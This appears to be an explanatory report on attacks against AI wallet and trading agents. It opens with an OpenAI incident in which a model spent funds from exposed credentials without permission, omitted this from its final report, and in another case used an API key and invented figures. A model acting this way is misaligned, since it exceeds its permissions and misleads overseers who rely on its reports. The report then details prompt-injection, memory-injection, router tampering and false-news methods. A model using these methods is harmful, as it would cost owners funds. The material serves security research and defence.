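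A human developer might have reasoned the same way, and few colleagues would have minded. The harm was probably trivial, but OpenAI is concerned that the model used "its own judgment about likely harm" in place of the account holder's permission. The same reasoning would be more dangerous if the funds had value and the model misjudged the harm. The Free Press Journal relays the point that on Ethereum's main network the model would have taken real ether. It would probably have found little there, since accounts with public credentials don't keep real money for long, but owners also expose keys and passwords by accident. The same article says OpenAI has reported another case, in which a model used an exposed API key without permission and then invented figures it could not retrieve.

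### What the final report left out

The model reported the task as complete without mentioning whose money had paid the fees. OpenAI says the final response "did not disclose" the spending. Engadget writes that the model hid the spending from OpenAI, and Protos describes the omission under the subheading "Let's keep quiet in the final report", which is not a quotation from the log. The log passages quoted in the press contain no plan to conceal anything.

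A short summary of a coding task leaves out most of what happened, so an omission alone is weak evidence of intent. This omission is harder to excuse than most because the spending already appeared in the log as an ethical question. Readers of the summary needed that fact more than almost any other, and without it they had no reason to look further.

OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, 91 days later. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) attributes the discovery to an audit of earlier model runs, and The Free Press Journal says that the company had expanded its internal monitoring that month. The owner of an agent like Lobstar Wilde could learn of a mistake within minutes, because the agent posted its gifts on X and strangers tagged him, whereas OpenAI had only the log.

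The omission matters more because the incident happened in training, where high scores make the behaviour behind them more likely. If the scoring software checked only that the contracts were running and that what the summary said was accurate, the model would have received full marks. The press accounts don't say how OpenAI scored the task or whether it removed the run from the training data.

OpenAI's version is credible on the main points because the company had the full log and published details that reflect badly on it. But outsiders can't check it because the report leaves out the address, the amount and the credentials. The Free Press Journal reports that nobody has identified the account's owner. The transaction must be on Sepolia's ledger, which is as public as Ethereum's, but without the address nobody can tell it apart from the thousands of others that developers make. Withholding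 the credentials is reasonable, and publishing the address would have nearly revealed them.

The company says it has since blocked live internet access in cases like this one, and that its monitoring now covers all traffic and alerts security staff if a model gets online anyway. Grigera Naón counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list of cases where models acted against instructions or safety rules. Cutting the connection works for a training exercise, which can run on a simulated network, but a wallet agent has to be online to make payments, so its operator would need another way to stop it from using keys it finds.

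## What have experiments shown about attacks on wallet agents?

Researchers who attack their own agents know exactly what the model read and can repeat the test, which nobody could do after the thefts from Grok's and AIXBT's wallets. In the most detailed experiments on wallet agents, Patlan and colleagues from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation attacked ElizaOS in 2025. Marking strangers' text as untrusted stopped a plain request for money, but false entries in the agent's memory got past the same defence. Tests on models from 2026 suggest that many direct attacks now fail, though they still work when the agent's software presents a stranger's message as the user's. Other researchers have found services that change an agent's commands after the model has written them.

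### An attack for each part of the context

Patlan and colleagues define an attack as a limited addition δ to one or more of the four parts of an agent's context, which turns the context c_t into

c* = c_t ⊕ δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ β

β limits how much the attacker can add. Without changing the model itself, the attacker tries to make P(a* | c*) high for some action a* that would not have been legitimate in the original context, such as a transfer to the attacker's address.

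| Part of the context | Attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts, p | Direct prompt injection | The winning message in Freysa's first game |
| Outside data, d | Indirect prompt injection | A reply on X that asks an agent for ether |
| Fixed knowledge, k | None named | None |
| Stored history, h | Memory injection | A false record of an earlier conversation |

They name no attack on fixed knowledge, presumably because users can't add to it. That restriction protects it only while nobody else can edit the files. They mention a related case in which hackers changed the character files of agents on Virtuals Protocol, the platform behind AIXBT, to promote tokens designed to cheat buyers. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), a later paper on agents that browse the web, adds the agent's plan as a target. An attacker who can edit the steps an agent is following doesn't need to persuade it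 to adopt a new goal.

Memory injection has a direct and an indirect form. In the direct form, the attacker edits the stored history, which requires access to the agent's database. In the indirect form, the attacker only sends the agent a message, and the agent stores it. The tampered context of one round then becomes part of the history for the next:

c*_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_{t−1} ⊕ c*_{t−1})

Anyone who can talk to the agent can try the indirect form.

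### A reply on X that cost real ether

Patlan and colleagues tested an agent that ran on ElizaOS, posted and answered replies on X, and had a wallet on the Sepolia test network. They wrote a reply asking it to send 0.001 ETH to an address they supplied, and it did. They then made the same request for Ethereum's main network, where the agent held real ether, and it sent the money again. The amount was worth about $2 at the time, but they found no safeguard in the software that would have stopped the transfer.

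The reply was an ordinary request, of the kind an owner might make, with no code or disguise. The agent's standing instructions help to explain why it worked. Patlan and colleagues published the prompt for the X module with their own defence added, and even that version tells the model to include an action whenever a post asks for one on its list. Nothing checked who was asking, and an agent with those instructions and a transfer function will tend to pay people who ask.

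As a defence, the researchers put posts and replies between tags that marked the text as data. They told the model not to follow instructions inside the tags and to be careful about transfers of funds. The previously successful request then failed.

This is limited evidence for the defence, because the message it stopped was mild. The defended prompt also tells the model twice to act on requests in the post, while warning it not to follow harmful ones. The model still has to identify the harmful requests from little more than their wording.

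### How false memories got past the defence

No prompt-based defence on X blocked a malicious transfer request if the owner had recently made a genuine transaction through another channel. ElizaOS stores the conversation history from all users, apps and sessions in one database and regularly adds material from it to the context. The context therefore included a similar earlier payment, which made the new request look normal to the model.

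Patlan and colleagues then planted a false history of their own. They sent the agent a Discord message that ended with a harmless question about flowers. The rest of the message imitated the agent's records, including one of a payment to the attacker's address. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked the agent for a transfer, ElizaOS retrieved the false record and the agent sent the ether to the attacker. They ran this test on Sepolia, so nobody lost real money.

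Marking text as data helped little here because the user really had asked for a payment, and the model took the recipient from its history. The marking is meant to stop the model from following instructions in the text, but the model may still treat the text as true.

The false record carried over from Discord to X because the modules for both services read the same memory. The defence on X was designed for hostile posts on X, but this text had come in through Discord. One message could therefore affect every later user of a shared agent, long after the attacker had left. Separate memories for each user would have blocked this route, but would not have stopped an attacker who could write to the database.

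Patlan and colleagues also tested that stronger attacker on an agent that makes transfers on Cosmos, a family of linked blockchains. They added an entry to the agent's database with an instruction to replace the recipient in future transfers. When a user then made a valid transfer request on a test network, the agent paid the attacker. The attacker must first break into the database, but many ElizaOS agents keep their memory with online storage providers, so a thief might gain access to the memory without getting the wallet's key.

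### How CrAIBench tests these attacks

A few demonstrations can't show how often an attack works, so Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 166 simulated wallet tasks and 685 attack cases. Of these, 135 tasks and 564 cases need several steps. The single-step ones are mainly for testing small models.

The tasks fall into three environments. The first covers basic blockchain operations such as transfers and staking (locking up tokens to earn a return), and its attacks are blunt. The second covers trading, and its attacks sound plausible in many tasks. The third covers NFTs and votes in DAOs, which are organisations run by their token holders, and its attacks are the most manipulative. In a typical trading task, the agent checks the price of ether and places an order that follows the recent trend. The attacker may want it to buy a different token, take a different action, or repeat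 the user's request with altered details.

CrAIBench runs on AgentDojo, an existing framework for testing agents against prompt injection, which checks the state of the simulated environment after each run. The wallets, prices, votes and memory are all simulated. In a memory attack, the test software inserts a false passage into the prompt and describes it as a summary of past actions. The success rates therefore apply only when an attacker has already stored a false entry in the agent's memory and the agent has retrieved it.

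The multi-step tasks were tested on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. Each was tested under three different system prompts. The default prompt had no particular warnings. A security prompt warned the model about risky instructions, including those in its memory, and a confirmation prompt told it to get the user's explicit approval before any transaction. All three prompts marked retrieved text as data, as the ElizaOS defence had.

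### Success rates by model and by prompt

Pooling the three environments and the three prompts, and counting every multi-step attack case equally, gives these rates of success for the attacker:

| Model | Prompt injection | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 34% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 55% |

Stronger models resisted both prompt injection and false memories better, but the improvement was much larger for prompt injection. Patlan and colleagues conclude that models give more weight to their own history than to outside text. They found a similar gap when they tried to make Browser-Use, an agent that browses the web, leak a user's personal details. Prompt-based defences stopped most prompt injections, but a single false memory still often worked.

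The comparison between false memories and prompt injections may overstate how much of the difference is due to memory. Both attacks used the same core wording, but the prompt injections came in a conspicuous wrapper from AgentDojo, which had been public for some time and which Claude Sonnet 3.7 may have learned to recognise. The false memories had a neutral introduction. In a sample run published by Patlan and colleagues, the memory also appears in a message labelled as coming from the user, and models generally give such messages more weight than data from a tool. The result matters to agent developers because they make the same choice about labels, but different labels might have narrowed the gap.

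The prompts made a large difference, and the strictest one had a high cost:

| System prompt | Prompt injection | Memory injection | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Security | 25% | 71% | 87% |
| Confirmation | 9% | 49% | 35% |

Data marking alone is a weak defense, as the default row shows. It stopped the simple request on X, but more than half of the benchmark's prompt injections still succeeded, including about three quarters of those against GPT-4o.

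The confirmation prompt blocked the most attacks, but the agents also completed far fewer tasks. Much of that drop is probably due to the benchmark, because an agent that stops to ask for approval fails its task if nobody answers. Some of those tasks would have gone ahead if an owner had been there to approve them.

In the trading environment, agents with the confirmation prompt completed 29% of ordinary tasks but carried out the attacker's goal in 45% of memory attacks. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 2 of 78 tasks and 54% of attacks. An ordinary task may take several correct steps where an attack takes only one, which explains part of the difference. But the false memories probably also led the models to treat confirmation as no longer necessary.

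Results from the NFT and voting environment support this explanation. Some of the false records there claimed that the user had approved the action in advance, and memory attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 31% of the time with the security prompt and 60% with the confirmation prompt. A model that looks for the user's approval in its context can find a false approval that the attacker put there. Approval given through a separate channel, such as a notification on the owner's phone, wouldn't have this problem.

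### Training a model to resist false memories

The best defence Patlan and colleagues tested was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training set had 2,199 blockchain requests, versions of those requests containing false memories, and 3,000 ordinary requests. GPT-4o supplied short reasoning for each task.

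The test of the fine-tuned model used the 31 single-step tasks and 121 memory attacks. The attacks succeeded 85.1% of the time against the original model and 1.7% of the time (2 of 121) against the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning raised the share of attacked tasks completed correctly from 44.6% to 85.1%. The fine-tuned model also completed 87.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original. Prompt-based defences on the same model stopped only about 30% of attacks.

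The improvement is too large to be chance, though with 121 cases the true rate could be as high as about 6%. It is much less clear how well the improvement would hold up outside the test. The same team wrote the training examples and the attacks, and they report no attempt to design new attacks against the fine-tuned model. Each task had one step, while real agents often have to take many.

The training probably taught the model to keep to the user's current request when the memory contradicts it, which is a narrower skill than spotting a lie. This helps if the request includes the recipient's address. But if a user asks the agent to pay Alice and only the memory holds her address, a false address there wouldn't contradict the request.

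### Tests on models from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a re-run of CrAIBench on current models. The closest experiment is *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), which tested agents with real accounts instead of simulated ones. The researchers installed OpenClaw, the framework behind Lobstar Wilde, on a rented server and gave it test accounts for email and group chat and a real Solana wallet with a small balance.

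Researchers ran 169 attacks on each of five models. The attacks came through seven channels, including three chat services, email and files, and had five goals, one of which was a transfer from the wallet. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded, and they also checked records of concrete effects, such as transactions.

| Model | Group chat, 15 cases | All other channels, 154 cases | Total |
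|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 8% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 23% | 29.6% |

Every group-chat attack, in which a stranger in a shared chat mentioned the agent by name and made a direct request, worked on every model, including Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted nearly all the other attacks. Each model received one request for a wallet transfer on each of three chat services, and all 15 requests succeeded. Zhao and colleagues traced the problem to OpenClaw's code. It gave tool results their own label but passed messages from group members to the model under the label "user", so the model had no reliable way to know that the person asking wasn't the owner.

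This is the same failure as in the ElizaOS test on X, more than a year later and with much better models. A stranger's request reached the model labeled as the owner's, and the model carried it out. Developers can correct the label in the software, but better training can't fix it.

Models differed in real ways on the other channels, but each attack ran only once per model, so small gaps mean little. The main results are sorted by channel rather than by goal, so they don't show how often attacks on the wallet worked outside the chats. One technique was to claim that the agent's context had just been reset and direct it to files the attacker had chosen. Lobstar Wilde's owner gave it a similar order after it crashed, and an agent that expects such orders is a natural target for fake ones.

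A smaller test used a newer model. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes 20 sessions in which Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku operated a wallet on a test blockchain. Six of the ten tasks contained an indirect injection. Opus 5.5 ignored or declined five of the six, including a false invoice and a request to hand over ownership of a contract. Haiku reported trying to carry out two of the six, the ownership transfer and a fake token giveaway designed to empty the wallet.

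The task's documentation pointed to a fake bridge, a service that claimed to move tokens between blockchains, and both models proposed a deposit into it. The user wanted a bridge deposit, so the documentation contained no instructions that went against the user's wishes. To avoid the mistake, a model would have had to know that the address was false. Only an allowlist and another check outside the model refused the deposit. The sample is tiny, with one run per model and task, and the researchers told the models that they were on a research network, which may have made them more careful.

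Attackers can also try many times. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes figures that Anthropic published in November 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, which show attacks succeeding 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. These figures are for coding agents, not wallet agents. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, as in the formula applied earlier to Freysa, the rate after a hundred attempts would be about 99%. The lower measured rate suggests that some set-ups resisted repeated attempts while others failed quickly. Owners can't easily tell in advance which kind they have.

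Accidents may cause more harm than attacks. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran five current models on them. The set covers agents of all kinds, so its rates aren't specific to wallets. For each incident, they made a matched control that lacked only the supposed cause. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. For all five models, rebuilt incidents without an attacker caused more harm than those with prompt injection. Wang and colleagues point out that defences against prompt injection look for injected instructions, which most accidents don't contain.

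### Services that change the call after the model has written it

Many agents send their requests to models through a router, a service that passes them on to one or more providers and returns the answers. Developers use routers to reach several models with one account, to save money, or to get access in regions where providers don't offer it.

The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which reads the request as plain text and sends it to the provider over a new encrypted connection. The router handles the answer in the same way, so it can copy or change the text in both directions.

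Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers, of which 28 were paid services bought from online shops and 400 were free ones from public communities. The team worked at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses and at two companies, Fuzzland and World Liberty Financial, according to VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*. Their results were:

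| What the router did | Routers |
|---|---|
| Changed tool calls to insert malicious code | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used planted Amazon cloud credentials | 17 |
| Took ether with a planted signing key | 1 |

The planted credentials had no legitimate use, so any use showed that someone had copied them from the traffic. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites 18 routers that abused credentials, apparently the 17 plus the one that took the ether.

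*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post rewritten from the full paper, explains the procedure. The researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, executed every command that came back and watched the effects. The router that took the ether got less than $50. Two of the nine that altered calls did so only under certain conditions, so a short test would have missed them. One altered calls only after handling 50 requests, and the other only when the agent was running without human approval on certain kinds of software project.

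An altered call is hard to detect. Suppose Bob's agent reaches its model through a dishonest router, and Bob asks the agent to send 1 ETH to Alice. The model writes a transfer call with Alice's address. The router replaces her address with a different one and returns the call in the same format. Bob's software cannot compare this call with what the model wrote, so the plugin signs it with Bob's key.

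Afterwards, the provider's records would show a correct answer to an ordinary request, and the blockchain would show a valid transaction with a genuine signature. Bob's log would show a call to the wrong address, apparently written by the model, so he would probably conclude that the model had made a mistake or that someone had fooled it. Only comparing his log with the provider's would reveal the change.

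In the notation of Patlan and colleagues, the router changes the action a_t after the model has chosen it and leaves the context c_t unchanged. Defensive prompts and fine-tuning can't prevent this, since the model has already chosen the correct action. Such a theft would also fail the test for persuasion, because the model never produced the call that moved the money.

Bob's case is an inference from the study. The nine routers that Liu and colleagues caught changed commands and software packages for a coding agent, not payment addresses. But a transfer call is sent as the same kind of text, and they also tested four agent frameworks, including OpenClaw, with their own malicious router. Crosley reports that none of the four checked whether a call had changed on the way. At least 99.6% of altered calls arrived in a valid format, although a permission request or other local control could still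 have stopped some of them.

The researchers' signing key passed through the router in plain text, and somebody used it to take the ether. An agent that keeps the key out of its context, as ElizaOS does, never sends it to the router.

The nine altered-call cases are about 2% of the routers tested, but that isn't an estimate for all routers, because the sample came mostly from Chinese-language markets and communities and left out large business services. The tests may also have missed malicious routers in the sample, since some may alter calls only under conditions the tests never met.

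Honest routers can expose their customers too, because many buy access from other routers that the customer didn't choose and can't see. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys, and other services sent their customers' traffic through them. In that traffic, 99 credentials appeared in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

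Attackers have also targeted routers that developers run themselves. In March 2026 someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router. They collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from the computers they were installed on. Nobody has publicly linked this to the thefts from Grok's wallet, AIXBT or Bankr's users.

Liu and colleagues tested a filter that refuses commands involving unapproved web addresses or packages. By Crosley's account, it blocked every altered call in their main test but none from an attacker who knew how it worked. Liu and colleagues also propose that providers sign each answer so that the agent can check whether it was altered, but no major provider was doing so when they wrote. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) suggests running the router in a trusted execution environment, like the one that protected Freysa's key, and reports that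 its prototype blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described. The trusted environment would also stop a router from copying keys, but signing answers would not, because the agent sends the key with its request.

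## Can a trading agent be steered into bad trades?

In simulations, researchers have steered trading agents into bad trades by changing the news, prices or account records that the agents read. There appears to be no documented case of anyone doing this to a deployed agent. The manipulated agent buys or sells in an ordinary market, and the attacker profits by trading on the other side. A rule about who may receive money, like the one in DX Terminal Pro's vaults, doesn't stop this because, unlike in the Grok and AIXBT cases, the agent never sends the attacker anything.

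### A planted report in a thin market

In the simplest version, an attacker buys a token, publishes a false report that it is about to rise, and sells once the agent has bought. Suppose the token trades in a single pool that holds 60,000 tokens and $20,000, charges no fee, and keeps the product of the two amounts constant, like the pool in the Lobstar Wilde estimate. The attacker and the agent each have $10,000.

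| Step | Pool afterwards | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60,000 tokens, $20,000 | $0.33 |
| The planter buys 20,000 tokens for $10,000 | 40,000 tokens, $30,000 | $0.75 |
| The agent reads the report and buys 10,000 tokens for $10,000 | 30,000 tokens, $40,000 | $1.33 |
| The planter sells 20,000 tokens for $16,000 | 50,000 tokens, $24,000 | $0.48 |

The planter has made $6,000. The agent's tokens are worth $4,800 on paper but would sell for only $4,000, so the agent has lost the same $6,000. Every transaction was valid, and the agent paid only the pool.

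If the agent ignores the report, the planter can sell the tokens back and lose only the fees. With a 1% fee on each trade, a failed attempt costs about $200 and a successful one earns about $5,650. The planter breaks even if about one attempt in 30 succeeds.

The profit depends on the market being small. In a pool a hundred times deeper, the same two purchases would earn the planter about $100, which is less than the fees. The profit also grows quickly with the number of agents that act on the report. If five agents with $10,000 each had bought in the small pool, the planter would have made about $35,700, almost six times the profit from one agent.

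People steered each other into bad trades long before there were trading agents. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes the Farmland Partners case, in which the people behind a false report bet against the company's shares before publishing it. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, automated the manipulator's role in a simulated market. His trading program controlled a language model that posted to a feed other traders read, and the program learned to slant the posts to increase its own profit.

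### False news works better than false instructions

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, measured how often one false item changes an agent's decision. Their agent, built on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model, used prices, technical indicators and news to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 American-listed shares. They recorded its decision on real data, then added a false item and counted any change in the action or the quantity as a successful attack. In 150 control runs with nothing added, the decision never changed.

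False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of 3,750 runs, while text that tried to override its instructions did so in only 14% of 3,000 runs. The agent's trading rules told it to act on news, so a false report could change its decision without overriding them. Patlan and colleagues' false memories had got past data marking in a similar way.

Two short reports of misconduct by a company's executives changed the decision on all 15 shares in every run. Signs of credibility seemed to matter more than the claim itself. When Wang and Saxena removed the source or the urgent tone from one report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. That comparison used one share and five runs per wording, so it is much weaker evidence than the result across 15 shares.

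Wang and Saxena ran another 990 tests with false reports modelled on real events, such as takeovers and regulatory decisions. The agent changed its decision in 55% of them, but made exactly the trade the report favoured in 48%. If an agent that buys memecoins made the favoured trade as often, the rate would be far above the one in 30 that the planter needs in the example.

Larger models resisted only some of the attacks. Five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false item came in a block marked as adversarial, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline. The 46% figure is more realistic because an attacker would be unlikely to label a planted report as fake, but it comes from only three stocks and 12 reports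 chosen for their strength. Wang and Saxena did not test the strongest models of autumn 2026.

In another test, several copies of the model shared the decision. When three analysts reported to an aggregator, which passed a combined view to the trader, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the three debated as equals, it stayed at 74%, because the debate turned the false story into an apparent consensus. Adding models helped only when one of them was assigned to compare the others' findings.

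The simulated owners often didn't lose money. Wang and Saxena fed the agent false reports throughout a two-month replay of trading in six shares. The agent had $10,000 and another $10,000 borrowed. Because the market was rising, reports that encouraged buying left it with $1,309 more on average than it had without them. Reports that encouraged selling left it with $309 less. A single false report made almost no difference.

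This simulation could not show how someone who plants false news would profit, because it replayed past prices and the agent's own orders never moved them. In the small pool, the planter's entire profit came from the agent's orders moving the price. Wang and Saxena estimate that an order from one agent would cost at most $5 to $20 in price movement for shares as widely traded as these. Their results show that false news can control an agent's trades, but the profit in a thin market is an inference from how such markets work.

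### One day of altered headlines

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tested a less conspicuous change on a different kind of trader. This trader was a program that combined a price forecast with a language model's score of how positive each headline was, and ordinary code then made the trades. It started with a simulated $1 million, traded ten large American stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, and gained 19.2% without interference.

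They then altered the headlines about one company on one day and reran the whole period, repeating this for every company and every day with news. Human readers could not see the changes, which either stopped the model from recognising the company's name or added hidden negative text. The first kind reduced the final return by 3.7 percentage points on average, or about $37,000, and the second by 3.2 points.

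In the worst case, altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 lowered the return by 17.7 points. Altering Nvidia headlines the next day raised it by 4.6 points. One changed trade alters how much money is available for later trades, so its effect can grow or reverse over a year.

Even in the worst case, the program gained about 1.5%. Rizvani and colleagues conclude that an owner would probably not notice the attack because the account was still making money. The owner sees only the actual return and has no run with clean headlines to compare it with.

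### False prices and false holdings

Other attacks leave the news alone and change what the agent knows about the market or its own account. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave simulated agents $5,000 each and replayed one October of prices for about 100 shares in the Nasdaq-100 index. One agent chose its own tools as it went along, and the other followed a fixed sequence of steps. Their returns over the month were:

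| What the researchers changed | Agent that chose its tools | Agent with fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.8% | About +1% |
| News stories | +5.3% | +5.8% |
| Stored records of past trades | +1.9% | −0.2% |
| The agent's reading of its current holdings | +9.8% | −61% |

The false news did more damage than the first column shows, because the same agent gained 11.6% when it received genuine news. The other agent's 5.8% figure is hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues call it close to that agent's normal result but report normal results of 0.91% and 0.99% in their other tests.

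The false holdings had opposite effects on the two agents. The first was told at every step that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying. The stock rose, and the agent earned more than it would have without interference. The second was told that it always owned some, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, and the agent built up a large bet against a rising price that shrank its $5,000 to about $1,929.

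In another test, the researchers fed an agent false prices showing that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60%. It spent 78% of its cash on the shares, sold everything the next day after the false prices recovered, and a day later mistakenly counted the Apple shares among its holdings. Lobstar Wilde made a similar mistake about its own wallet without anyone interfering.

Changing an agent's account records requires access to its software or to the service that supplies the data. An attacker doesn't need that access on a thin market, where buying a token can move its real price. In the example, the planter's first purchase more than doubled the token's price, and an agent that follows trends might have bought for that reason alone.

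The results of *TradeTrap* are best read as demonstrations, because each covers one month and the simulation left out fees and the effect of the agents' own orders on prices. Some mistakes probably also made money because the market was rising.

Only one of these experiments used cryptocurrency. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote real Bitcoin news with small changes to figures, causes or tone, and learned from the agent's reactions which changes worked best. It altered 27% of the agent's decisions. It could also add a psychological bias, such as overconfidence, to the agent's instructions, which someone who can only post online couldn't do.

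Few designs include a check against such reports. In an earlier survey, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic trading systems and found none that both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets' coverage.

### What the models lost on their own in Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, a public competition run by the research lab Nof1, shows how badly models can trade without any known manipulation. On 18 October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, with no human intervention. Ross's *Zero alpha* reports that each model could trade six crypto assets and made a decision every three minutes. The models received only numerical market data, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, so planted news or social-media posts could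 not reach them.

The first season ended on 3 November. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300 in just over two weeks. The exact figures are uncertain, since Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives GPT-5's loss as 63%, and ForkLog notes that the competition's own website showed worse results. ForkLog also reports that DeepSeek had at one point earned more than $13,000 but then lost nearly all of it.

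Season 1.5, which ended in early December 2025, moved to American shares and ran four simultaneous competitions. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that Grok 4.2, entered as an unnamed "Mystery Model", gained 12% on average and made money in all four. Most of the other models lost money. AIgazine, a weaker source, reports that Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the only two models to make a profit in the first season, each had a balance of about $5,950 shortly after Season 1.5 ended. The reversal suggests that luck and market conditions explained much of the first season's ranking.

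ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web, use more data sources and take several steps before trading. These changes would make the test more like ordinary use and also expose the models to text written by strangers. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told ThinkAdvisor that simply giving a language model money and letting it trade was "not a thing yet".

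### Telling a steered trade from a poor one

The steered agent in the worked example lost 60% of its money, but GPT-5 lost 59% in Alpha Arena without any known interference, so the size of a loss is weak evidence of its cause. Smaller manipulations would be even harder to spot. The six final balances in the first season had a standard deviation of about $3,400, so a planted report that cost one model $500 would not have stood out from the ordinary variation.

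An agent's stated reasons don't help much in detecting manipulation either. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents cited news for 29% of their decisions. Removing the news, or giving the agents headlines about the wrong companies, did not clearly lower their returns. With the wrong headlines, the return was 2.2 percentage points lower, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher. So an agent that bought because of a false report could give the same kind of explanation as one that had read a true report, and get much the same result.

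Better evidence would be a saved copy of what the agent read, together with trades by someone who bought just before the report and sold into the agent's order. Some doubt would remain, because a trader may sell after a price rise without having caused it. An owner who kept only the list of trades could not tell a planted report from a bad guess by the agent.

Wang and Saxena cite no case of someone steering a deployed language-model agent with false market information. The best-known precedent they give is from April 2013, when hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account. American shares lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. The Virtuals Protocol agents with hacked character files are a closer example, but Patlan and colleagues don't say that those agents bought any of the fraudulent tokens they promoted.

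The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A stolen payment leaves a missing balance and a recipient to trace, while a steered trade leaves a token that fell in price, which happens to memecoin traders every day. Developers also tend to keep profitable agents private. The opportunity is growing, since Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their trading accounts in 2026. Agents that read public posts and buy small tokens are the most exposed. Those that trade widely held shares are poor targets for a lone attacker because their orders barely move the price.

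## What does a blockchain record prove about an agent's action?

The blockchain record of a stolen payment proves that one address sent a certain amount to another at a certain time, and that whatever produced the signature had access to the key. It doesn't prove that the owner allowed the payment, that a model chose it, or that anyone deceived the model. Similarly, you can't tell from a list of trades alone whether an agent was manipulated or just unlucky.

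A blockchain record does not even show that a model was involved. Base would hold the same record if a person had entered AIXBT's 55.5 ETH tip by hand. Protos describes AIXBT as an account that "purports to be" an AI agent, and the AI Incident Database also calls it a "purported" trading agent.

### Why a valid payment may be unauthorised

Validity is a condition that any computer on the network can work out. It needs only the transaction *t* and the current state of the ledger *S*, which includes all balances, sequence numbers and contracts:

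valid(t, S) = yes or no

Authorisation is a relation between the transaction and *G*, the set of actions that the owner has allowed:

t is authorised if t ∈ G

*G* depends on what the owner wrote, said and agreed to, and most of that never reaches the ledger.

No procedure that reads only a transaction and the ledger state can decide whether the payment was authorised. Bob's agent might send 1 ETH to Alice because Bob asked it to, or because a stranger did. If everything else is the same, the transaction and ledger state are identical in both cases, so the procedure gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. Better node software can't fix this, because nothing the software reads shows who made the request.

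The owner can put some of that information on the ledger. Suppose Bob moves his ether into a contract that pays only Alice and his landlord, and at most 1 ETH a day. Call the set of payments that the contract permits *C*. A payment from the contract is now valid only if it belongs to *C*, so every valid payment is also authorised as long as

C ⊆ G

meaning that the contract permits nothing that Bob hasn't allowed. That is hard to achieve. If Bob wants to pay Alice only after she finishes a job, a stranger could still talk the agent into paying her early, and that payment would be in *C* but not in *G*. The contract can check whether the job is done only if someone reports it to the ledger, and then Bob is relying on whoever makes the report.

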